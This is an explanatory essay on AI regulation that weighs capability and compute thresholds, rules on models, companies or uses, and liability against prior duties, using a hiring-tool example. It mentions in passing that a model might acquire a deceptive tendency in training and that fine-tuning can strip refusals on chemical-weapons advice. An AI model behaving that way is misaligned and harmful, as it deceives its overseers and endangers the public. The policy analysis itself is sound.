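# Light-touch regulation below a frontier capability threshold, or oversight of all AI

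## What a capability threshold is and where AI rules attach

In AI regulation, a capability threshold is a line set by what a model can do, above which its developer owes extra legal duties. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), by company founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said it was important to let companies and open-source projects develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Some developers, officials and scholars hold a version of that view today. They want new safety rules to apply only to the few most capable models, leaving everyone else free to build. Others reply that harm depends on how people use a system, and that a modest model can do a lot of damage if it sorts job applications or prices insurance. They want oversight of AI wherever it is deployed.

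The three founders were writing about superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). They proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above their threshold. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer could deploy a system. They also suggested a joint project under the major governments or, failing that, an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Companies might adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then follow.

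The exemption frees models below the capability threshold only from the kind of regulation the post describes and does not change other laws. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the risks of existing AI also needed mitigation, though they considered these comparable to the risks of other internet technologies. They gave no figure for the threshold and named computing resources as another way to set it.

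They also did not settle whether the line should move. Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI". One is systems at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the group changes as the field advances. The other is any model above a set level of risk, which will eventually include models far behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the moving sense and counts general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The OpenAI post reads more like the fixed sense, since it was concerned with systems more powerful than any technology yet built. A model that needs special treatment this year may drop out of a moving category next year, while a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary developers.

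### The model, the company or the use

Lawmakers have mostly attached legal duties to the model, the company that builds it or the way someone uses it. Suppose a firm of a dozen people takes an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on past job applications and sells employers a tool that scores new applicants. The firm is a developer because it has substantially modified a model, and each employer that runs the tool on applicants is a deployer. Under the EU definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the firm is instead a "provider" because it markets the system under its own name, and the employer is still a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority.

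Rules on models apply when a model has some specified property. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the usual argument for this approach, which is that the developer does the compliance work and everyone else can use the model as they see fit.

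The hiring firm would have had no duties under SB 1047, and probably none even if it had started from a covered model. The final text, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, covered a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU also exempts most fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses less.

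This lenience is risky because a downstream company may remove the original developer's safeguards, for example by training a model to stop refusing requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) set out three responses: put duties on the downstream company, make the original developer guard against harmful modifications, or rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. They expect that duties on the original developer will be necessary. They would hold direct regulation of downstream developers in reserve because those developers are numerous and varied, and rules can burden small ones the most.

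Rules on companies apply to the organisation as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour these for frontier AI, and their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers with banks. A medicine already on the shelf does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Some AI dangers also come from failures inside the company rather than from any single model, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging the safety systems. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups, including the hiring firm, but it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

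Legislators can combine the two triggers. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law, applies to developers of models above a compute threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law sets apart "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute count includes later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, so the hiring firm is not covered as long as the model it started from was well below the threshold.

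The EU's AI Act regulates hiring tools by their use, whatever the size of the underlying model. It classes systems that employers use to recruit or select people as high-risk, and Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, expressly includes tools that "analyse and filter job applications". The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page include a tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview, and a CV-matching tool whose rankings recruiters can override. Software that only schedules the interviews is exempt because it has no bearing on who gets the job.

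The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) similarly covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person in areas that include employment. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

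Supporters of use-based rules argue that they leave model developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules can handle frontier models, because legislators would have to foresee the uses of a general-purpose model, and an employer has little chance of detecting a deceptive tendency that the model acquired in training. This objection is much weaker for rules on hiring tools, since their use is known and their typical failure, unfairly rejecting applicants, is familiar.

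### Before the harm or after it

Lawmakers also choose when a rule takes effect. Prior duties apply before anyone is harmed, and can require a developer to obtain a licence, commission an audit, or write a risk assessment. Liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues or a regulator brings a case. A prior duty might require the hiring firm to test its tool for bias before the first sale, while liability alone would let it start selling immediately but make it answer in court if the tool turned out to discriminate.

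Both rules on models and rules on use can work in advance or after the fact. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many use-based regimes are in practice preventive. One example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services or to opportunities such as jobs. SB 1047 combined the two approaches. Developers would have had to submit safety plans in advance, and the state attorney general could have sought damages if a failure to take reasonable care led to catastrophe.

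Colorado's original AI Act, of 2024, required impact assessments. Its replacement drops them but keeps duties of transparency and documentation, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports. As introduced, the replacement bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189*, also set out how to divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits under existing law, and it created no new right for individuals to sue.

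Liability works less well when harm is fast or very large. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each case, and the developer of the model that made the frauds possible might face no consequences.

### Why a capability line becomes a compute line

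OpenAI asked for a capability threshold, but legislators who want one have usually written a threshold of training compute instead. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The main reason is timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a system can do only after the developer has trained or even deployed it, when it is too late to impose conditions on the training.

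A developer can, by contrast, estimate compute before training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 10,000 such chips for a year, so no developer would carry one out by accident. Cloud providers and other outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

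Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that writing dangerous capabilities directly into the trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for them, at a time when the public depends on those same developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

In Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the US government has since rescinded, a compute threshold took the place of a capability test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the order's two definitions. The first described models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The second was based on a count of operations and determined who had to report, although it was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote something better. The EU's law keeps capability in its definition. Its stricter duties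 apply to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any model above a compute threshold does so. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and they add that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on it. Later evidence supports their caution. More inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers, can make up for less training compute. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute-threshold regimes, found that every regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference compute.

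### The range of views

The positions in this debate range from very little new law to a great deal. The table summarizes five of them in simplified form and shows what each would mean for the hiring firm.

| Position | Most capable models | Models below the line | The hiring firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules below the line | New prior duties, such as audits | Existing law | No new duties |
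| Existing law only | Existing law | Existing law | Liable if the tool discriminates |
| Light duties below, heavy ones above | Testing, incident reports, security | Mainly documentation | Usually nothing, as it only modified a model |
| Use-based rules for all | Duties that depend on the use | Duties that depend on the use | Covered, because hiring is a sensitive use |
| The same prior duties for all | Licences, audits or assessments | The same | Treated like the largest developer |

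Laws and people's views rarely fit a single row. SB 53 belongs in the first row, and a California Assembly committee analysis called it "very light-touch" even towards the developers it covers. The EU's AI Act belongs in two, with graded duties for general-purpose models and separate rules for sensitive uses, although EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay its implementation. Some supporters of frontier rules also want rules for other AI. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls for federal regulation of the frontier but says it will not be enough, because discrimination, deepfakes and scams also come from weaker systems. Toner and Fist made the same point about their own proposals. Ball and Ramakrishnan are much warier of use-based rules but accept that some may be warranted.

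The last row is nearly empty. HB 1709 came closer to it than most proposals because it applied to both narrow and general-purpose systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it defined a decision so loosely that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Their example is a little unfair, because by their own account the bill exempted at least those corporate users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, but a larger employer could have faced the problem. Even so, the bill covered only decisions with a material effect on people's access to services and opportunities, just as the EU leaves interview schedulers alone.

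Hardly anyone proposes identical rules for a spam filter and a frontier model, but people disagree about whether models below the threshold need any new oversight. For the hiring firm, the question is whether the prospect of a discrimination suit is a sufficient safeguard, or whether someone should have to check the tool before it ranks any applicants.

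## The case for leaving development below the frontier free

People who would exempt ordinary models from new rules rarely deny that those models can hurt someone. Most accept that a firm should answer in court if its hiring tool discriminates, but they object to also imposing duties on the firm before any harm occurs. OpenAI's founders gave two reasons for this position in 2023, and investors, think tanks and open-source developers have added others. The arguments have different premises, so a critic can reject one and still accept the others.

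### Matching burdens to risk

OpenAI's founders based their argument on the size of the danger. They thought society's likely ways of handling the AI systems of 2023 were appropriate, but that superintelligence might threaten human survival, so governments could not simply react after harm had occurred.

The argument has three premises. First, a duty imposed before any harm occurs burdens every developer who complies, whether or not their model would have hurt anyone, so only a serious expected harm can justify it. Second, the harm from an ordinary model is limited enough that a court can order compensation for the victim and the developer can fix the fault. Third, a far more capable model could cause a catastrophe that no company has the means to repair. If all three hold, the law should act in advance only against the risk of such a catastrophe and otherwise wait until harm occurs.

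Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by sorting harms by kind. It treats the most advanced models as a national security matter, chiefly because of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It treats the problems of everyday chatbots as social and consumer issues, which call for different rules.

The claim that ordinary harms are limited is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on judging incidents one at a time, but a flaw in a popular hiring tool can affect thousands of applicants, and most of them will never learn why an employer turned them down. Such harms can add up to a large one even if no single case looks like an emergency. The claim is stronger for harms that victims notice, such as a fraudulent charge on a bank account.

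### Keeping regulators' attention on the dangerous models

The founders also warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on superintelligence. This argument depends on skilled inspectors being scarce and the worst dangers coming from a few projects.

Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, the most capable models would need an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. Under such a rule, each harmless model that CAISI also had to test would make it more likely that a dangerous one was released untested.

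This is a good reason not to make one small agency oversee every AI system in the country, but a much weaker reason to leave ordinary systems without any oversight. An employment regulator can check hiring tools without taking biologists away from CAISI. In August 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed dividing even frontier oversight by field. Specialized private evaluators would each work under an agency that already knows the field, with cybersecurity under one department and biological risks under another.

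### Fixed costs and small firms

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance but a start-up cannot. On a Lawfare podcast, Perault added that impact assessments are especially hard for small teams because they have to foresee how a product might be misused long after its release.

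An audit that cost $200,000 would take 10% of a year's revenue from a firm that brings in $2 million, but 0.001% from one that brings in $20 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics describes legal review and documentation as fixed costs that smaller firms cannot easily absorb. Perault argues that if only a few companies can afford to build models, consumers will have fewer products to choose from.

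The size of these costs is an empirical question, and Perault's article gives no figures. Legislators could also reduce a duty for small firms rather than drop it, for instance by asking for a short form instead of an audit.

Lawsuits are expensive for small firms too, as Andreessen Horowitz concedes. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls litigation a tax on a start-up's time and asks legislators to consider limits on it, including caps on statutory damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and a presumption that the user is responsible for what a prompt produces. Each defendant would also pay only its own share of the damages, so a rejected job applicant could not recover a bankrupt developer's share from the employer. Each limit may be fair to a small defendant, but together they would weaken the liability that is supposed to replace duties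 imposed in advance.

### Open research and open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot see who runs the model or take it back. If the law makes the company liable for misuse by strangers, the company has a strong reason not to publish. Andreessen Horowitz uses this argument against developer liability, and it applies equally to a duty to assess every downstream use. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng urged governments not to pass regulations that stifle open-source development.

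Free models help competition because a small company, such as the hiring firm, can build on one without renting from a larger rival. The security benefit is harder to judge. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a Senate forum that thousands or even millions of people inspect open code and find flaws that might stay hidden in a closed system. He was describing software, whose source code a programmer can read line by line, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model that way. He also told the senators that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how models reason, which was wrong then and still is.

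However, outsiders can run an open-weight model as often as they like, test attacks on it and study its internal workings. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines, so that no data leaves the building.

Nobody can recall a published model, so the argument depends on open models below the threshold being incapable of catastrophic harm. That may not stay true for long. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

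### Existing law

Many opponents of new rules also think the law already forbids most of what people fear from ordinary AI. Perault compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who attack someone with one but has no special regime for how companies make them. Andreessen Horowitz similarly asks whether it is better to prosecute fraudsters or to make everyone who builds a potentially useful tool predict how a fraudster might use it. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that American regulators of consumer protection, employment and medicines already apply their general statutes to AI. In its view, a law written for one technology can ban useful applications and still miss harmful ones.

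The hammer comparison works for deliberate misuse but is less helpful when the product itself is at fault. Governments regulate how companies make cars and medicines, partly because buyers cannot inspect the brakes or the chemistry. An employer buying a scoring tool has much the same difficulty checking it for bias.

The argument also depends on someone enforcing the law. Andreessen Horowitz accepts this and wants enforcement agencies to have more money and technical staff, since without them liability rules would be "paper tigers". People also disagree about whether existing statutes cover harms that people cannot see, such as an unexplained rejection.

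### How the proposals differ

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 its founders wanted an international authority for systems that did not yet exist. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to impose duties on today's frontier developers, including evaluating risks, publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and, for the larger developers, undergoing a yearly independent audit. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes the plan as codifying recent and pending state laws and then preempting the states.

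OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request more urgently that September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and called for mandatory national rules based on capability. He wanted the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and to leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers "nowhere near the frontier".

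OpenAI has become less strict in one respect, though. Its founders imagined an authority that could restrict how a company deployed a system, whereas under the blueprint CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. For ordinary products, OpenAI has moved towards more regulation. Lehane endorsed SB 1119, a California bill that would require age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. These duties apply in advance and depend on how a chatbot is used, so a start-up could owe them even if its chatbot ran on a modest model. In 2023 the founders had named audits as an example of the burdens that should not apply to weaker models. The exemption OpenAI supports now seems to cover only the rules on frontier safety.

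Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. It would be partly modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Independent auditors would check each year whether members had followed their own published safety frameworks, and later whether they met common standards. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework.

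Google says "widely-deployed AI" needs no new regulatory regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law. It still wants federal law to require chatbots to tell children that they are not sentient, and it wants generative AI services to be required to watermark what they produce.

Thomas (2026), who had proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April, noted that Google adopted the structure in June and that Hassabis followed in July with a personal essay. That essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body that would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. This would amount to a licence and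 would apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the benchmarks, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave development alone, even at the frontier. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities. It would also require developers to publish a few basic facts about a model, such as who built it and what it is for, but less powerful models would be exempt from the publishing requirement. The firm also supports new protections for children. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, Perault and the investor Guido Appenzeller argue that revenue may identify small developers better than compute or training cost.

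Cato's writers want a light touch for all AI. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in June for a presumption that entrepreneurs are free to use a general-purpose technology, with narrow responses to particular problems such as cybersecurity, and cited the American approach to the early internet as a success. Londono, a technology policy analyst at Cato, says a light touch lets the government act, as long as it avoids rigid rules before the benefits of a technology are clear. This leaves room for voluntary schemes such as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and several leading companies released in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a positive step in many ways, with some questions left open.

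Cato's August proposal goes further, accepting that a federal body should define which models count as frontier models and that federal agencies should have the final word on blocking a release. Even at the most market-minded of these groups, some writers now see a role for government in overseeing frontier models.

### A threshold without a number

OpenAI's founders did not give a figure for their threshold. Three years later, the company's blueprint refers to "specified capability thresholds" but still doesn't specify them, though it builds on state laws such as SB 53 that do contain numbers.

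The 2023 post treated the systems of its day as ordinary. The best public model at the time was GPT-4, and models that anyone can download have since overtaken it. By the founders' reasoning, if GPT-4 was safe enough to exempt, a cheap model of equal ability probably is too, unless people have found more harmful uses for it.

The case is harder to make for later models. By June 2026 OpenAI was writing that advanced systems had begun to show worrying abilities in hacking and biology. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If so, the abilities that now justify mandatory rules for a handful of laboratories will also appear in other companies' models.

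The arguments for leaving development below the frontier free conflict once small companies can build models that might be dangerous. In 2028, a start-up of twelve people might train a model that is as good at breaking into computers as the best of 2026. If burdens should match risk, the rules should cover that model, because the damage it could do does not depend on the size of the company. But the aim of sparing small firms fixed costs favours exempting it, as does the worry about overstretched regulators if dozens of other start-ups have done the same. These arguments all supported one policy in 2023 because the models that might become dangerous were likely to come from large companies.

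The 2026 proposals would treat this start-up differently:

- Google would begin with a threshold of 10^26 training operations but wants a capability standard to replace it soon. That standard would ask whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. The start-up would probably have to join the FARO.
- Hassabis's benchmarks would keep pace with the field. If the standards body raised the bar as the best models improved, the start-up's model could be exempt even though the body had once tested its equal.
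- Lehane wants duties in proportion to capabilities and risks, which would cover the start-up, but only for well-resourced laboratories, which would not.
- Under a revenue threshold of the kind Andreessen Horowitz prefers, the start-up would be exempt until it earned enough money.

Raising the threshold over time is reasonable if society has adapted in the meantime. Lehane cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before offensive abilities spread. If defenders used that time well, a model with 2026-level hacking ability could do much less damage in 2028. Biological threats are harder to defend against, since no software update can protect people from a new pathogen. Anyone who wants to raise the threshold therefore needs a way to tell, for each danger, whether defences have caught up, but neither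 Hassabis nor Lehane describes one.

### Two charges of self-interest

Some critics say a high threshold conveniently exempts the products of the company proposing it. In May 2023, everything OpenAI sold was below the line its founders had proposed. A month later, Perrigo reported in TIME (*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023) that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes a paper OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

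Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* counts the campaign as a success because the draft that EU legislators approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. But the draft does not show OpenAI caused that result, especially since two much larger companies wanted the same thing.

OpenAI could fairly reply that risk depends on how a model is used, as people who favour use-based rules also believe, and that an employer knows it is hiring while the maker of a general-purpose model may not. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI also encouraged the EU to create a separate category for powerful "foundation models", which came with duties of its own. In 2026 it is asking for binding rules on itself. But the position it took in Europe is hard to reconcile with concern for small firms, because moving the strictest duties from a model's maker to whoever applies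 it would put them on companies like the hiring firm.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses the industry of changing its views with the political climate. It points out that Sam Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and 15 months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI now supports some bills it once declined to endorse and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

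Andreessen Horowitz faces a similar charge as an investor in start-ups that new rules would affect. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) surveys 18 of its investments, including companion apps linked to suicide and a company that runs fake social media accounts for advertisers. Johnston also notes that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund. The selection is openly hostile, since Johnston picked the most notorious investments. But by Johnston's account, some of these companies designed products to exploit gaps in consumer protection, which is awkward for a firm that wants to rely on existing law. Andreessen Horowitz says its incentives favour safety because its funds run for 10 to 20 years and would suffer if the public turned against AI.

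Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, that large companies want heavy rules at the frontier to keep rivals out. In LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Andrew Ng says some large technology companies are spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source. Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that incumbents had used Senate forums in 2023 to argue for licensing that would largely shut out competitors.

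Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replies that some challengers have also asked for government intervention, and that a safety rule is not "regulatory capture" just because a large company likes it. A threshold also answers part of the complaint, since rules that bind only the biggest laboratories add no costs for a start-up far below the threshold. A company about to cross it and compete with the leaders has the most to fear.

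That company would be especially exposed if its future rivals controlled the regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might start with a handful, and concludes that members should not decide who has to join. Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority. Google's proposal would mix independent directors with industry representatives, but it does not say which group would be larger. It would also send final audit reports to the FARO in confidence, to protect security findings and intellectual property. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a harsh audit reflected a real danger or a wish to slow a competitor.

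## The case for overseeing every AI deployment

Advocates of wider oversight focus on how a system affects people, regardless of the model's size. Suppose a welfare office uses a simple statistical model, small enough to run on a laptop, to flag claims that look fraudulent. If it checks 100,000 claims a year and wrongly flags 2% of them, 2,000 households may lose money they need for rent. A far more capable model that never leaves a laboratory harms no one in this way, although someone might steal it. No threshold of compute, revenue or capability would cover the welfare office's model.

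In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". They mean that an employer, an insurer or a public agency usually chooses the system, while the people it is used to judge have no say. By their account, more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice has moved power towards whoever runs the software. They expect chatbots and AI agents to have the same effect, because the companies selling them have similar incentives.

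Brennan and her co-authors also say that AI often fails at basic tasks, a judgement that was shaky in June 2025 and is weaker now. Their argument about power does not depend on it. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) that an accurate system can be more dangerous than a biased one, because powerful organisations will find it more useful and may abuse it. For example, police could use facial recognition that worked equally well on every face to follow anyone through a city.

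This shows that a small model can do great harm, but not that most deployments do. The welfare office's model would be harmless if the office used it to forecast how many envelopes to order. The argument therefore supports rules that depend on how a model is used. Justifying a rule for every deployment requires a further premise, such as that nobody can tell in advance which uses will hurt people.

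### Harms that rarely reach a court

A rejected applicant would struggle to win a discrimination case over the hiring tool, though people who favour existing law expect victims to sue. The applicant would first have to learn that the employer used the tool, and such tools are "often invisible to those judged by them", as Brennan and colleagues put it. The applicant would then need to find out how it scored people and compare the scores of different groups, using data that only the firm or the employer holds.

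Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, adds that most laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution, but some harms have none of these. At work, managers might let software sort job candidates, set working hours, monitor performance and suggest whom to fire. Each step seems minor, but together they change who has power in the workplace and who can object. A local newspaper may lose readers and advertising to chatbots that summarize its reporting without clearly copying any one article. By the time anyone can see the pattern, the institution may already depend on the technology.

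A victim who can prove an injury may still be unable to show who caused it. Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that courts usually limit liability to harm a company could have foreseen. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Product liability law also treats a component separately from the finished product, but fine-tuning alters the component itself. If the hiring firm's tool discriminated, it might be impossible to tell how much of the bias came from the open-weight model and how much from the firm's own training.

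These difficulties are a better argument for notice and record-keeping than for approval in advance. If employers had to tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and keep the scores, suing would be much more practical. Someone who prefers existing law could accept those duties with little change to their position. The case for checking a system in advance is stronger where compensation would come too late, as when a family loses its benefits and then its home.

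### Proof of safety before release

The most demanding proposal is the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, which the advocacy group Accountable Tech wrote with AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in August 2023. It says governments should start by vigorously enforcing existing laws, and should write clear prohibitions that are easy to administer. It would also require companies to prove, at every stage of a system's life, that the system is not harmful. The three groups do not want the burden of proof to fall on underfunded agencies or people who have already been harmed. Responding to a Senate plan for AI, Kak and Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, also called for rules that put "the onus on companies to demonstrate products are safe".

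They base their proposal on how medicines are approved. A drug company screens thousands of compounds, tests the promising ones on animals and asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try them on people. It then runs three phases of clinical trials before applying to sell the drug. The FDA approves roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter those trials, and companies must keep monitoring approved drugs once patients are using them.

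Accountable Tech and its partners say they are not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", and that oversight of AI would have to be faster and more flexible. They would apply different tests to a tool that detects disease, a system that screens job applicants and a general-purpose language model. Regulators could ask for more testing or changes before approving a system, and would then publish its documentation in a federal database.

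Under this plan, the firm selling the hiring tool would have to show before its first sale that the tool worked as advertised and that the firm had looked for foreseeable harms such as bias. Every year after that, it would need civil rights and privacy assessments, with outside auditors who had full access to the system and its data. The plan bans fully automated hiring and firing, so an employer could not legally let the tool reject people with no human involved. It also bans predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition and facial recognition in public spaces.

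The comparison with medicines suits the hiring tool better than it suits a general-purpose model. A clinical trial tests one treatment for one condition. Wang and Barocas explain that evaluators can do something similar with a predictive system, which is built for a single task such as forecasting who will repay a loan. The evaluators hold back some cases with known outcomes and count how many the system gets right. A generative system, such as a chatbot, learns general patterns instead of one task, so it isn't obvious what evaluators should measure. Its benchmark scores are a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular workplace, especially after fine-tuning.

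Wang and Barocas make this criticism of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Requiring developers to prove a general-purpose model harmless has the same problem, only worse, because no set of tests could cover everything people might do with it.

### Who decides which harms are exceptional

A threshold also influences which harms lawmakers look for. Google is, in Gondwe's words, "helping define what counts as an AI problem" by treating frontier dangers as exceptional and other harms as familiar. Cyberattacks and biological threats are dramatic and easy to picture, while slow changes to employment, journalism or education are harder to see, partly because people get used to them.

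Gondwe gives copyright as an example of a harm that seems familiar but hides unequal power. Google supports tools that let website owners restrict automated use of their material. A large media company has lawyers and engineers to use them, while a freelance journalist may never learn that a company trained a model on their articles. Gondwe also worries about Google's suggestion that other countries could accept models approved by its proposed regulator, the FARO. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America would then inherit an American list of dangers, which might leave out failures in local languages or dependence on foreign cloud services.

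Gondwe does not reject frontier regulation and warns against dismissing the plan just because it comes from Google. The FARO would need a public-interest majority on its board, legally required and independently administered funding, and public summaries of its audit findings. For everyday AI, Gondwe wants regulators to ask who can appeal an automated decision, who controls the data, and who pays for the electricity and water that AI uses.

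A company can use the word "frontier" to excuse itself from disclosure. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, on the grounds that the model "isn't at the frontier". No statute defined the term, so OpenAI was interpreting its own voluntary commitments. This is a good reason not to let companies set the threshold, but a legislature could still set one.

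In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp blame longtermism for part of the attention that catastrophe receives. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any present injustice. They call the result an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the arithmetic favours one kind of moral theory over others, including theories in which benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation of someone's rights.

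Supporters of overseeing every AI deployment take long-term risks seriously too. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against larger threats, so protecting people now may also help with the dangers that worry longtermists.

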